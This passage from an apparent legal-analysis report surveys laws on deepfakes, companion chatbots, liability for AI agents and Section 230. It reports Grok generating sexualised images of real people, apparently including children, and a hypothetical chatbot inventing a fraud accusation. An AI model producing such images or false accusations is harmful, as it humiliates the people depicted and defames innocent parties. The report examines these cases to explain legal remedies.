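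To have an image removed, the person shown, or someone acting on their behalf, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, explains how to find it and states a good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent to its publication. Unlike a copyright notice, the request needs no declaration under penalty of perjury, and it doesn't matter who took the original picture. The platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

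The uploader has no statutory right to file a counter-notice, and a platform that removes an image in good faith is protected from liability even if the image turns out to be lawful. As with the NO FAKES Act, the safest response for the platform to a doubtful request is therefore to delete the image.

The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It does not apply to email.

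### Enforcement so far

Victims cannot sue a platform under the Act. If 48 hours pass without a response, they can report the platform to the FTC, as the agency explains in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The Act treats a failure to comply as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek a penalty for a first violation. It often cannot do that under its general ban on unfair practices. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). A platform that ignored 100 valid requests could owe about $5.3 million, but the money would go to the government.

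In May 2026 the FTC sent letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, warning that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for removal requests. A company could fix that by adding a request form, and the Act would not stop it from making more images. No FTC lawsuit against a platform under the Act appears to be public as of early December 2026.

Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the Act. In September a court in Ohio sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison, the first sentence under the Act. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that he harassed several women with real and AI-generated sexual images, and posted fakes of boys from his community. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Those crimes probably account for most of the sentence, because the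 Act's maximum is two or three years for each offence. The Act still filled a gap, because Ohio had no law specifically about deepfakes. The privacy association IAPP reports that almost every other state has some criminal rule on them.

The Justice Department has also seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* reports. A seizure can remove thousands of images at once, without a request from each woman.

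A court that convicts someone under the Act must order them to compensate the victim for losses. The victim may therefore get some money, but only if a prosecutor brings and wins the case.

### The DEFIANCE Act

The Senate's text of the DEFIANCE Act would let anyone who is the subject of an "intimate digital forgery" bring their own civil claim. It would extend a federal right to sue that Congress created in 2022 for people whose real intimate images were shared without consent.

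According to Semblen's bill-tracking page, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, the bill would let a victim sue anyone who knowingly made or shared the forgery, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The victim would have to show that the defendant knew there was no consent or recklessly ignored whether there was. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence.

The fixed sum would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the forgery was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A victim with larger losses could claim those instead, along with the defendant's profits. A court could add punitive damages and legal fees, order the defendant to delete the images, and let the victim sue under a pseudonym. Victims would have ten years to sue from when they discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later.

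The fixed sum of $150,000 is 30 times the $5,000 that the NO FAKES Act would give an individual. It would make a lawsuit worthwhile for someone with no lost income, and lawyers might take such cases without charging in advance. But a plaintiff would collect much less from a student with no savings.

Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to an earlier version in 2024, arguing that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy group, replies that the bill targets the people who make and spread the images. The knowledge requirement supports the foundation's reading, since a platform rarely knows about a particular image before somebody reports it, but Lummis's objection is stronger after a report.

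The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by 2 December. The media personality Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a House vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before this Congress ends in early January.

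### The British offence of creating an image

In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent has been a crime since January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it a crime to create such an image or ask someone else to create one. These offences came into force on 6 February 2026.

Prosecutors have to show that the defendant acted intentionally, that the person shown did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had consented. They do not have to prove a sexual motive or an intention to cause distress. The defendant can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse. A conviction can lead to prison or an unlimited fine.

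The British offence applies before anyone publishes the image, when there is still a chance to prevent the worst of the harm. But it is harder to detect, because the victim may never learn that the image exists.

| | TAKE IT DOWN: crime | TAKE IT DOWN: removal | DEFIANCE Act | British offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case? | Prosecutor | Victim asks for removal; only the FTC can sue | Victim | Prosecutor |
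| Against whom? | Publisher | Platform | Maker, sharer or requester | Maker or requester |
| Does harm matter? | Intended or actual harm, for adults | No | No | No |
| What can the victim get? | Compensation after a conviction | Removal within 48 hours | $150,000 or more and deletion | Possibly compensation after a conviction |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since May 2025 | In force since May 2026 | Passed by the Senate only | In force since February 2026 |

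### Grok as a test

In late December 2025, users of X began replying to people's photographs with requests for xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter them, typically by putting the person in a bikini. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, where the person and their followers could see them. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt writes that Grok would do this to almost anyone, including children.

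The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The group did not see the users' requests, so it could not determine how many images showed real people who had not consented.

The American statute was of little use at the time. Its criminal provisions had taken effect immediately in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), but the removal duty was still four months away. Many of the pictures also fell outside the Act because it borrows its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 statute. That definition requires nudity or sexual conduct, and a bikini covers the body parts it lists.

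The British definition is wider because it includes people shown in their underwear, but lawyers could argue about whether a bikini counts. The offence of requesting an image fits the Grok episode because users typed the requests and Grok generated the images. However, it came into force too late to cover the requests users made in January.

People and regulators therefore turned mostly to older or more general laws.

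| Legal label | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Women in a proposed class action in California | Sued xAI, alleging that the images falsely implied they had posed for them |
| Product liability | The writer Ashley St. Clair | Sued xAI in New York in January, alleging that Grok's design was defective |
| Data protection | British and Irish regulators | Opened investigations in February into the use of people's data |
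| Criminal law | Police in the United States; prosecutors in Paris | Arrested users; searched X's French offices in February |
| Platform law | The British regulator Ofcom; the European Commission | Opened investigations in January into whether X had managed the risks |

The women in California have won two early disputes. A judge let them keep their names secret, finding that they reasonably feared retaliation, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports. The court also refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling decides whether a picture of this kind is defamatory. But the ruling on names matters to other victims, because someone who has to reveal their name may prefer not to sue. The DEFIANCE Act would write protection for plaintiffs' anonymity into the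 statute.

In response to St. Clair's suit, xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there. A victim who had never used Grok would not have agreed to those terms.

The criminal cases have mainly been against users. Techdirt reports several arrests over child sexual abuse images made with Grok, some of which followed reports by X. In July, xAI sued a user over such images. The lawsuit fits xAI's view that whoever typed the request is responsible, but xAI chose to offer a tool that carried it out.

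Platform regulators can put more pressure on the company. Ofcom can fine a service up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the European Commission up to 6%. Both can examine how X assessed the risk before it released the feature, so they do not have to prove what happened to each person.

The fastest change came before any of these bodies had reached a decision. On 9 January X limited Grok's public image tool to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom had opened its investigation. It is hard to separate the effect of the law from the effect of bad publicity.

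In March, after the announcement, an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from producing non-consensual nude images of people in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. The Dutch charity Offlimits had brought the case and presented evidence that Grok could still make such images. Offlimits won the order without the proposed Dutch right in one's likeness, which was still a bill.

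Since 1 August, Minnesota's nudification ban has applied to websites and apps that let users make nudified images, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. The ban reaches the developers of these tools directly, which neither the TAKE IT DOWN Act nor the British offence was written to do. xAI's challenge to the law continues.

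### California's law on companion chatbots

Legislatures have also written statutes for harms that don't involve images. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots and some video game characters.

The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It must have a published protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm that includes referring at-risk users to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images for these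 users or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Suppose a 15-year-old chats for ten hours without a break and the operator, which knows the child's age, sends none of the three required reminders. If the family can show an injury and the court counts each missed reminder as a separate violation, the minimum damages would be $3,000.

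SB 243 would simplify parts of a case like Megan Garcia's. Her lawyers had to persuade a judge that Character.AI was a product and that its design was defective. Under the statute, a family could compare the operator's conduct with a list of duties. They would still have to connect the violation to the injury. Proving that the operator left out a required reminder may be easy, but it may be hard to show that the omission caused a death.

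Another weakness is that several duties apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor, so a company that never asks about age may avoid them. In a product claim, a family can argue that the missing age check is itself the defect. SB 243 leaves other claims available, so the family could bring a product claim alongside one under the statute. There is little evidence yet of how well the safety protocols work, and operators' first annual reports to the state on crisis referrals are not due until July 2027.

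### The law of the horse

Lawyers have argued since the early days of the internet about whether new technology needs its own law. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the American appeals judge Frank Easterbrook argued that it generally doesn't. A course that collected all the cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them would teach students little, because the useful principles come from the general law of contracts, property and torts. Easterbrook thought the same was true of computers. He also warned that "error in legislation is common", especially when technology is changing quickly, and advised lawmakers to get the general rules right first.

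Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach* (1999). He wrote that law, social norms, prices and architecture (the way a place or system is built) all constrain behaviour. Online, the architecture is largely software, which its designers can change. One of his examples is a ban on selling pornography to children. The ban is workable in shops because a shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child. Website operators in the 1990s could not see their visitors, so the same ban would achieve little online unless the law also changed how software identified visitors. Lessig therefore thought that studying cyberspace taught something general about how law can work through the design of technology.

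Easterbrook and Lessig were partly discussing different questions. Easterbrook mainly discussed how to study law and when to legislate, and Lessig did not argue that every new device deserves a statute. Their arguments can still apply to deepfake laws.

The bikini pictures support Easterbrook. In May 2025 Congress reused a detailed definition from its 2022 statute, and within months a popular tool was producing humiliating images that did not meet it. A general right against degrading uses of one's likeness, like the German personality right, does not depend on how much of the body the fake clothing covers. In Techdirt, Masnick makes a related criticism of Minnesota's law, calling it badly drafted and far too broad. Judge Donovan Frank was more sympathetic to the state, calling its ban on nudification tools "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology" in an order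 quoted in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026).

The 48-hour rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act supports Lessig's argument. A general right to sue the maker of a video does not remove the video, which thousands of strangers can quickly copy. The Act requires each platform to build a reporting system, so it changes the platform's architecture as well as the victim's legal rights.

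A statute can also be specific about the harm without being specific about the technology. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers an ex-partner's real photograph and an AI fake in the same way, so most of it would still make sense if people made forgeries another way. Easterbrook's objection applies more strongly to SB 243, because that law depends on a definition of a companion chatbot and requires reminders at fixed intervals.

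### What changes in case A

Suppose the maker of the fake video posts it on a large American platform, on a small foreign website and in an email to the victim's colleagues. The victim didn't take the original photograph.

The new law helps most with the large platform. Before May 2026, the victim had no copyright to rely on and would have depended on the site's own policy, the route that failed completely in the 2024 audit of X. The platform now has a legal deadline, and the victim only has to state that they are shown and did not consent. But if somebody crops the video and uploads it again, the new version is not identical, so the victim may have to send another request.

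The foreign website may ignore both the request and the FTC. The removal duty does not cover the email, although sending it could still be part of a crime.

If a video carried an "AI-generated" banner, its maker could also argue that it is not "indistinguishable" from a real one and so is not a digital forgery under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Prosecutors could reply that the banner does not change how realistic the body looks. The DEFIANCE Act and the NO FAKES Act would both settle this point in the victim's favour.

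The victim would also need another legal category to claim money from the maker without waiting for a prosecutor. State law may provide one, but the federal claim over real intimate images does not clearly cover fakes. If the maker had secretly filmed the victim and posted the recording, the victim could already sue for $150,000 in federal court, but whether the victim could claim that sum for a convincing fake depends on a vote in the House.

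## Who pays when an AI agent makes a mistake?

In case C, a traveller asked an AI agent to book one refundable hotel room, and it booked five non-refundable ones. Suppose each room costs €225. The traveller has spent €900 on four rooms that nobody will use, and will lose another €225 if the trip is cancelled. The hotel wants to keep the money. The travel company that offers the agent and the developer that built it would each prefer someone else to cover the loss.

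Courts have little experience with such disputes. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit wrote that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Judges therefore have to work from older rules. The table gives the likely results under general American law.

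| Label | Rule | Likely loser | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the hotel | People can make contracts through their software | Traveller | For the traveller: the hotel had reason to know the bookings were a mistake |
| Agency | An agent must follow instructions, but software is not legally an agent | Traveller, unless the travel company agreed to act as an agent | For the company: it only supplied a tool |
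| Negligence and product liability | Usually no compensation for pure economic loss | Traveller | For the company or developer: this loss belongs to contract law |
| Consumer law | A business must not mislead customers about what it sells | Travel company, if it broke a specific promise | For the company: it explained the limits clearly |

### Do the bookings bind the traveller?

Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that can act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can make a contract even if no human saw the terms or knew what the programs did. The drafters' notes explain that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. They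 also describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The hotel can therefore argue that the traveller made five bookings, just as if the traveller had clicked the button five times.

The drafters were mainly thinking of programs that follow fixed instructions, such as one that reorders stock when supplies run low. They predicted that software might one day learn and write its own instructions, and left courts free to adapt. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar Lauren Henry Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. Her argument would apply to someone who told an agent to "sort out my holiday". The traveller in case C gave a precise instruction, but the hotel never saw it, and contract law generally judges agreement by what the other side could reasonably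 observe.

UETA does let people cancel some transactions made in error. Suppose the traveller had typed "5" instead of "1" into the hotel's own booking bot, and the bot had offered no chance to correct the number. Under section 10, the traveller could cancel by promptly telling the hotel about the error, returning anything received and not using the rooms. The hotel could not remove this right in its terms, but it could avoid such cancellations by showing a confirmation screen.

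Section 10 does not give the traveller in case C the same right, because the traveller typed the request correctly and their own software went wrong. Unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, UETA leaves this to the ordinary law of mistake. An American court may release someone from a contract if they were mistaken about a basic assumption and the mistake made the deal much worse for them. They must also show that the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The hotel could argue that the traveller accepted the risk by giving a program access to a credit card.

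The traveller's best evidence would be the bookings themselves. Five rooms in one guest's name for the same night look slightly odd, but families and groups make bookings like that. If the agent had booked 500 rooms, the hotel could hardly claim not to have noticed anything.

Singapore's highest court dealt with a more extreme error in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused automated trades at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. The majority held that it had no right to. The judges looked at what the programmer of the profiting trader's software knew, and found that he had not known other traders would be acting by mistake. A hotel that never thought about faulty AI agents could rely on similar reasoning.

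### The UN's model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, but the law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

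Identifying the user can be hard when a travel company runs the agent for a customer. In its guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. In case C, these factors conflict. The travel company deployed the agent, but the traveller chose the task and would have received the rooms.

Attribution does not settle who finally pays. Article 8, which countries can leave out, would prevent the hotel from relying on the bookings if two conditions are met:

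- the traveller could not reasonably have expected the agent to make them;
- the hotel knew, or should have known, that the traveller did not expect them.

This would help the traveller more than the Singapore ruling, because the hotel could lose without actually knowing about the mistake. But the traveller would still need to show something that should have alerted the hotel. A traveller who had read news reports of agents making duplicate bookings might also fail the first condition. The parties can agree to exclude Article 8, so a hotel could exclude it in its standard terms unless consumer law prevented that.

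The Model Law does not cover the traveller's claim against the company that supplied the agent. The European Law Institute adopted separate model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025 (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026). EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from many online purchases, but not from hotel bookings for specific dates.

### Whose agent is the software?

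Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. If a human assistant had booked five rooms after the traveller asked for one, the assistant would have lacked actual authority for the extra four. The hotel could hold the traveller to those bookings only if the traveller had led it to believe that the assistant had authority. Otherwise, the hotel would generally have to claim against the assistant.

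The traveller loses this argument if the assistant is a program. The Restatement (Third) of Agency treats computer programs as their users' instruments, not as legal agents. A court could still borrow the idea of limited authority, but UETA's description of electronic agents as tools makes that less likely. The term "AI agent" is misleading because the traveller would probably have a better defence if a legal agent had made the mistake.

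However, the travel company could be the traveller's agent. If it agreed to arrange trips on the traveller's behalf, it had a duty to follow instructions, and the traveller could claim the €900 from it. The company's best defence is terms under which it only provides software and the traveller makes the bookings.

The company might instead be acting for the hotel, for example if the hotel pays it commission and lets it accept reservations. Courts often treat a principal, the person or business an agent represents, as knowing what its agent knows. The traveller could then argue that the hotel should have known the five non-refundable bookings were a mistake, because the company's system had received a request for one refundable room. That would strengthen the traveller's case under the law of mistake.

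### The Air Canada chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the software belonged to the seller. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt visited the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even after travelling, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied on 17 November, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference in fare.

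In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on that site.

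Rivers held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that somebody reasonably relies on. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and claimed C$880, based on a quoted fare of about C$380 each way. Rivers added taxes and charges to that fare and found that Moffatt should have paid C$979.48. He awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02.

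The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts do not have to follow it. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, and a better-prepared company might produce its terms. The tribunal's reasoning would help the traveller in case C if the hotel's own chatbot had wrongly described the rooms as refundable. It helps less against the hotel when the traveller's agent made the mistake.

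### When the software company is the agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the screening platform Workday. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). He argued that Workday was the employers' agent under three federal laws against discrimination based on race, age and disability.

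On 12 July 2024 a federal court in California let a case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent when employers delegated hiring functions to it, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The court distinguished software that helps reject candidates from a simple tool such as a spreadsheet. The legal agent was Workday, not its algorithm, so the ruling fits the view that software itself cannot be an agent.

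In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim for age discrimination, HR Dive reports. In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over a practice just because it affects older people worse. If that argument succeeds, the age claim could fail even if Workday was the employers' agent.

In the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. She also let one claimant's disability claim proceed, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. The order does not establish that Workday discriminated against anyone.

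Mobley's theory lets an outsider sue the software company directly. The traveller in case C would find it harder to use, because the anti-discrimination laws expressly cover an employer's agents, but no similar statute covers hotel bookings.

### When the user is the one who acts

Amazon sued Perplexity over the AI assistant in its Comet browser, which can shop in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts on their instructions. Amazon alleged that the assistant broke Amazon's terms and did not identify itself as an AI agent. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a judge granted an injunction on 9 March 2026, reasoning that the assistant needed Amazon's permission even if the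 customer had agreed.

The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on 4 August. It held that Perplexity was unlikely to have "accessed" Amazon's computers, because customers did so through their own computers. The court considered the assistant "a tool, not a person" under the statute. The judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an AI agent. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the Ninth Circuit the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to such agents.

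The court limited its ruling to access under these computer laws and the evidence before it. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the assistant.

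According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon has since filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If the evidence shows that Perplexity's servers played a larger part in the shopping, Amazon could argue that Perplexity did access its computers after all.

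The ruling protected Perplexity from this claim by treating the assistant as a tool, but that approach could leave users with more of the responsibility. In case C, if the traveller is the person who uses the hotel's website, the traveller may also be the person who breaks its terms. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through private terms of service. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks what legal claims Amazon might now bring against those customers.

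### Can the traveller claim in negligence?

The traveller's loss is purely economic, and tort law usually leaves such losses to contracts. If the travel company's contract with the traveller covers mistaken bookings, American courts will normally apply that contract, even if the company was careless. The contract may limit the claim, for example by capping the company's liability at the last 12 months of subscription fees. For a traveller who pays €10 a month, the cap would be €120.

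Even if the developer has no contract with the traveller, negligence law restricts the traveller's claim for financial loss. One reason is that financial losses can spread much further than physical ones. If a faulty update affected a million users, their missed flights and cancelled meetings could cause further losses for employers and customers. Courts have tried to prevent one careless act from leading to almost unlimited claims.

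California allows some exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), its Supreme Court let an airport restaurant sue a contractor whose delays had cost it business, although the airport's owner, not the restaurant, had hired the contractor. The work was meant to benefit the restaurant, and the harm was foreseeable. The traveller could argue that the developer likewise built its agent for people who book hotels. But in 2019 the same court refused to let local businesses recover purely economic losses from a gas leak that had driven residents away. The developer would point out that it serves a huge number of users, who can negotiate or choose their contracts with the travel company.

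A product liability claim is no easier. American courts generally do not allow one when a defective product causes only financial loss, and the new EU Directive also excludes such losses. French law has no general rule against recovering them, so a traveller in France might have a better negligence claim.

Misrepresentation may be an exception. Suppose the hotel allowed free cancellation for 24 hours, but the agent wrongly reported that it had booked one refundable room, and the traveller trusted the report and missed the deadline. The claim would then concern false information, as in Moffatt, as well as a mistaken booking. American courts often limit negligent misrepresentation to claims against businesses that supply information for others' commercial decisions, so a traveller booking a holiday might still lose. A clear record of what the agent reported would at least give the traveller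 some evidence.

### What did the travel company promise?

Consumer law gives the traveller a better chance if the company made a specific promise. An advert that the agent "always asks before it pays" would be false if the agent bought five rooms without asking. Many US state laws would then let the traveller claim the actual loss. A slogan such as "travel made easy" would probably be too vague to support a claim. The company's best defence would be evidence that it clearly explained when the agent could spend money and that the traveller switched off the approval step.

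In the EU, a digital service must also comply with the contract and meet consumers' reasonable expectations. If it does not, the consumer can ask the business to fix it and may be able to reduce the price or end the contract. These remedies mainly concern what the consumer paid for the service. A refund of a €10 subscription would not cover €900 in hotel bills, so the traveller would also need to claim damages under national law.

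Some travellers might ask their bank to reverse the payment. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but that limit does not apply if the person who made the payment had actual or apparent authority. A bank could argue that the agent had authority because the traveller gave it the card details to book hotels. The traveller would have a stronger complaint if the agent made the payment after the traveller had withdrawn its access.

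### California bars the autonomy defence

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 does not make the company automatically liable, since the company can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused the loss or that somebody else was partly at fault. In case C, the developer could not blame the agent's independence, but it could blame a travel company that disabled the confirmation screen. The law also leaves in place the limits on recovering pure economic loss.

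The law covers defendants who used AI, so it could also apply to the traveller. If the hotel sued over an unpaid bill, it might argue that the traveller could not blame the agent either. Similarly, under Article 10 of the Model Law, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party from following the law.

### Should an AI-run company answer for itself?

In June 2026 a state committee in Delaware, where most US companies incorporate, proposed a type of company run entirely by AI agents, called an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that the state would first test the idea in a "sandbox", a supervised scheme with temporarily relaxed rules. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, an AIC could sign contracts, own property and be sued in its own name.

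The proposal is not law. Jenkins (2026), writing for TheCorporateCounsel.net in July, expected legislators to introduce the bill in 2027.

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, promoted the plan in July with John Nay, the founder of the AI company Norm Ai. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presents it as a response to software that already makes contracts and pays suppliers. Nay had argued in 2023 that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company without a human in charge. If he is right, such companies could appear anyway, and a sandbox would let officials supervise them and gather evidence.

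A separate company could also make it easier to identify whom to sue. An AI agent can run as thousands of copies, change its underlying model or pass work to other agents, but a registered company would keep the same name and could own the money used to pay for the agent's mistakes. The hotel and the traveller could bring a claim without first working out which copy made a booking.

The main objection is that companies also limit their owners' liability. Jenkins asks why anyone would want an entity "designed to protect the owners of Skynet from liability", referring to the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Suppose an AIC runs a travel service and makes the same mistake for 2,000 customers, costing them €900 each, or €1.8 million in total. If the AIC has only €90,000 and no insurance, each customer might recover €45, even if its owners had already taken out large profits.

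Jenkins notes, however, that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts whether an AIC would shield its owners as supporters intend. Limited liability protects owners from a company's debts but not from responsibility for their own wrongdoing, so a victim could still argue that the owners were negligent in launching an unsafe system. In that case, victims could sue the AIC in addition to the people behind it.

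The plan's two public advocates also have a conflict of interest. The Next Web points out that one would run the scheme as a state official and the other's company is building it. This is a good reason for legislators to get independent advice on how much money or insurance an AIC should have, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying a similar idea, a status of "electronic person" for sophisticated robots. In 2020 it concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. Ordinary companies can already own AI systems, buy insurance and pay damages, so an AIC has to offer victims more than another defendant to sue. A requirement to hold enough insurance would do that, whether or not a human ran the company.

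## Which labels get past platform immunity and free-speech defences?

In the United States, a claimant who can prove every element of a claim may still lose to either of two defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online services immunity for content that others supply. The First Amendment protects speech against government restrictions, including awards of damages under state law. Both defences work better against some legal categories than others.

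### What Section 230 covers

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. For example, Meta would not generally be liable for a user's post inciting violence (*Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*, The Regulatory Review, 2026), though the victim can still sue the user.

A platform doesn't lose its immunity when someone complains about a post. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes a 2025 California case in which a website won after refusing to remove accusations about the claimants, even though the user who had posted them agreed to the removal.

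Section 230 immunity does not cover a service's own content. The statute treats anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information as a provider of it, so two parties can be responsible for the same text (*Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, 2026). Courts usually ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. A website keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling in a defamatory post, but not if it adds a false accusation.

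### Text that a model generates

AI developers have two main arguments for immunity. One is that the user is the real author. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that the lawyer Jess Miers has argued that output depends entirely on the user's instructions, though she concedes that this would be hard to prove in court. The other is that a model only rearranges what people wrote in its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, written by a lawyer whose firm represents Robby Starbuck, argues that this defence should fail if the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it.

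Both arguments are weak in case B, where the chatbot invented a fraud lawsuit. The customer who asked whether the company was reliable did not supply the accusation, and no website contained it. The developer would have a better defence if the chatbot had accurately quoted somebody's false blog post, or if a user had tricked it into writing the accusation. Miers told Reason that liability is hard to justify when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards.

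No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. In August, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described the statute's application to new generative AI products as an open question. Many chatbot lawsuits never reach that question. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that courts dealt with Garcia's and Walters's cases under ordinary product, negligence and defamation rules.

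The closest rulings concern advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued Meta over fraudulent adverts on Facebook and Instagram that had led them to buy Chinese penny stocks. They alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the text and generated images from the scammers' instructions. On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, reasoning that although the scammers had inspired the wording, it was "still the creation of Meta".

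On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned the same kind of fraud. Those claimants complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts, and he held that spreading other people's content is protected. The other case had a different outcome because it concerned generating the content.

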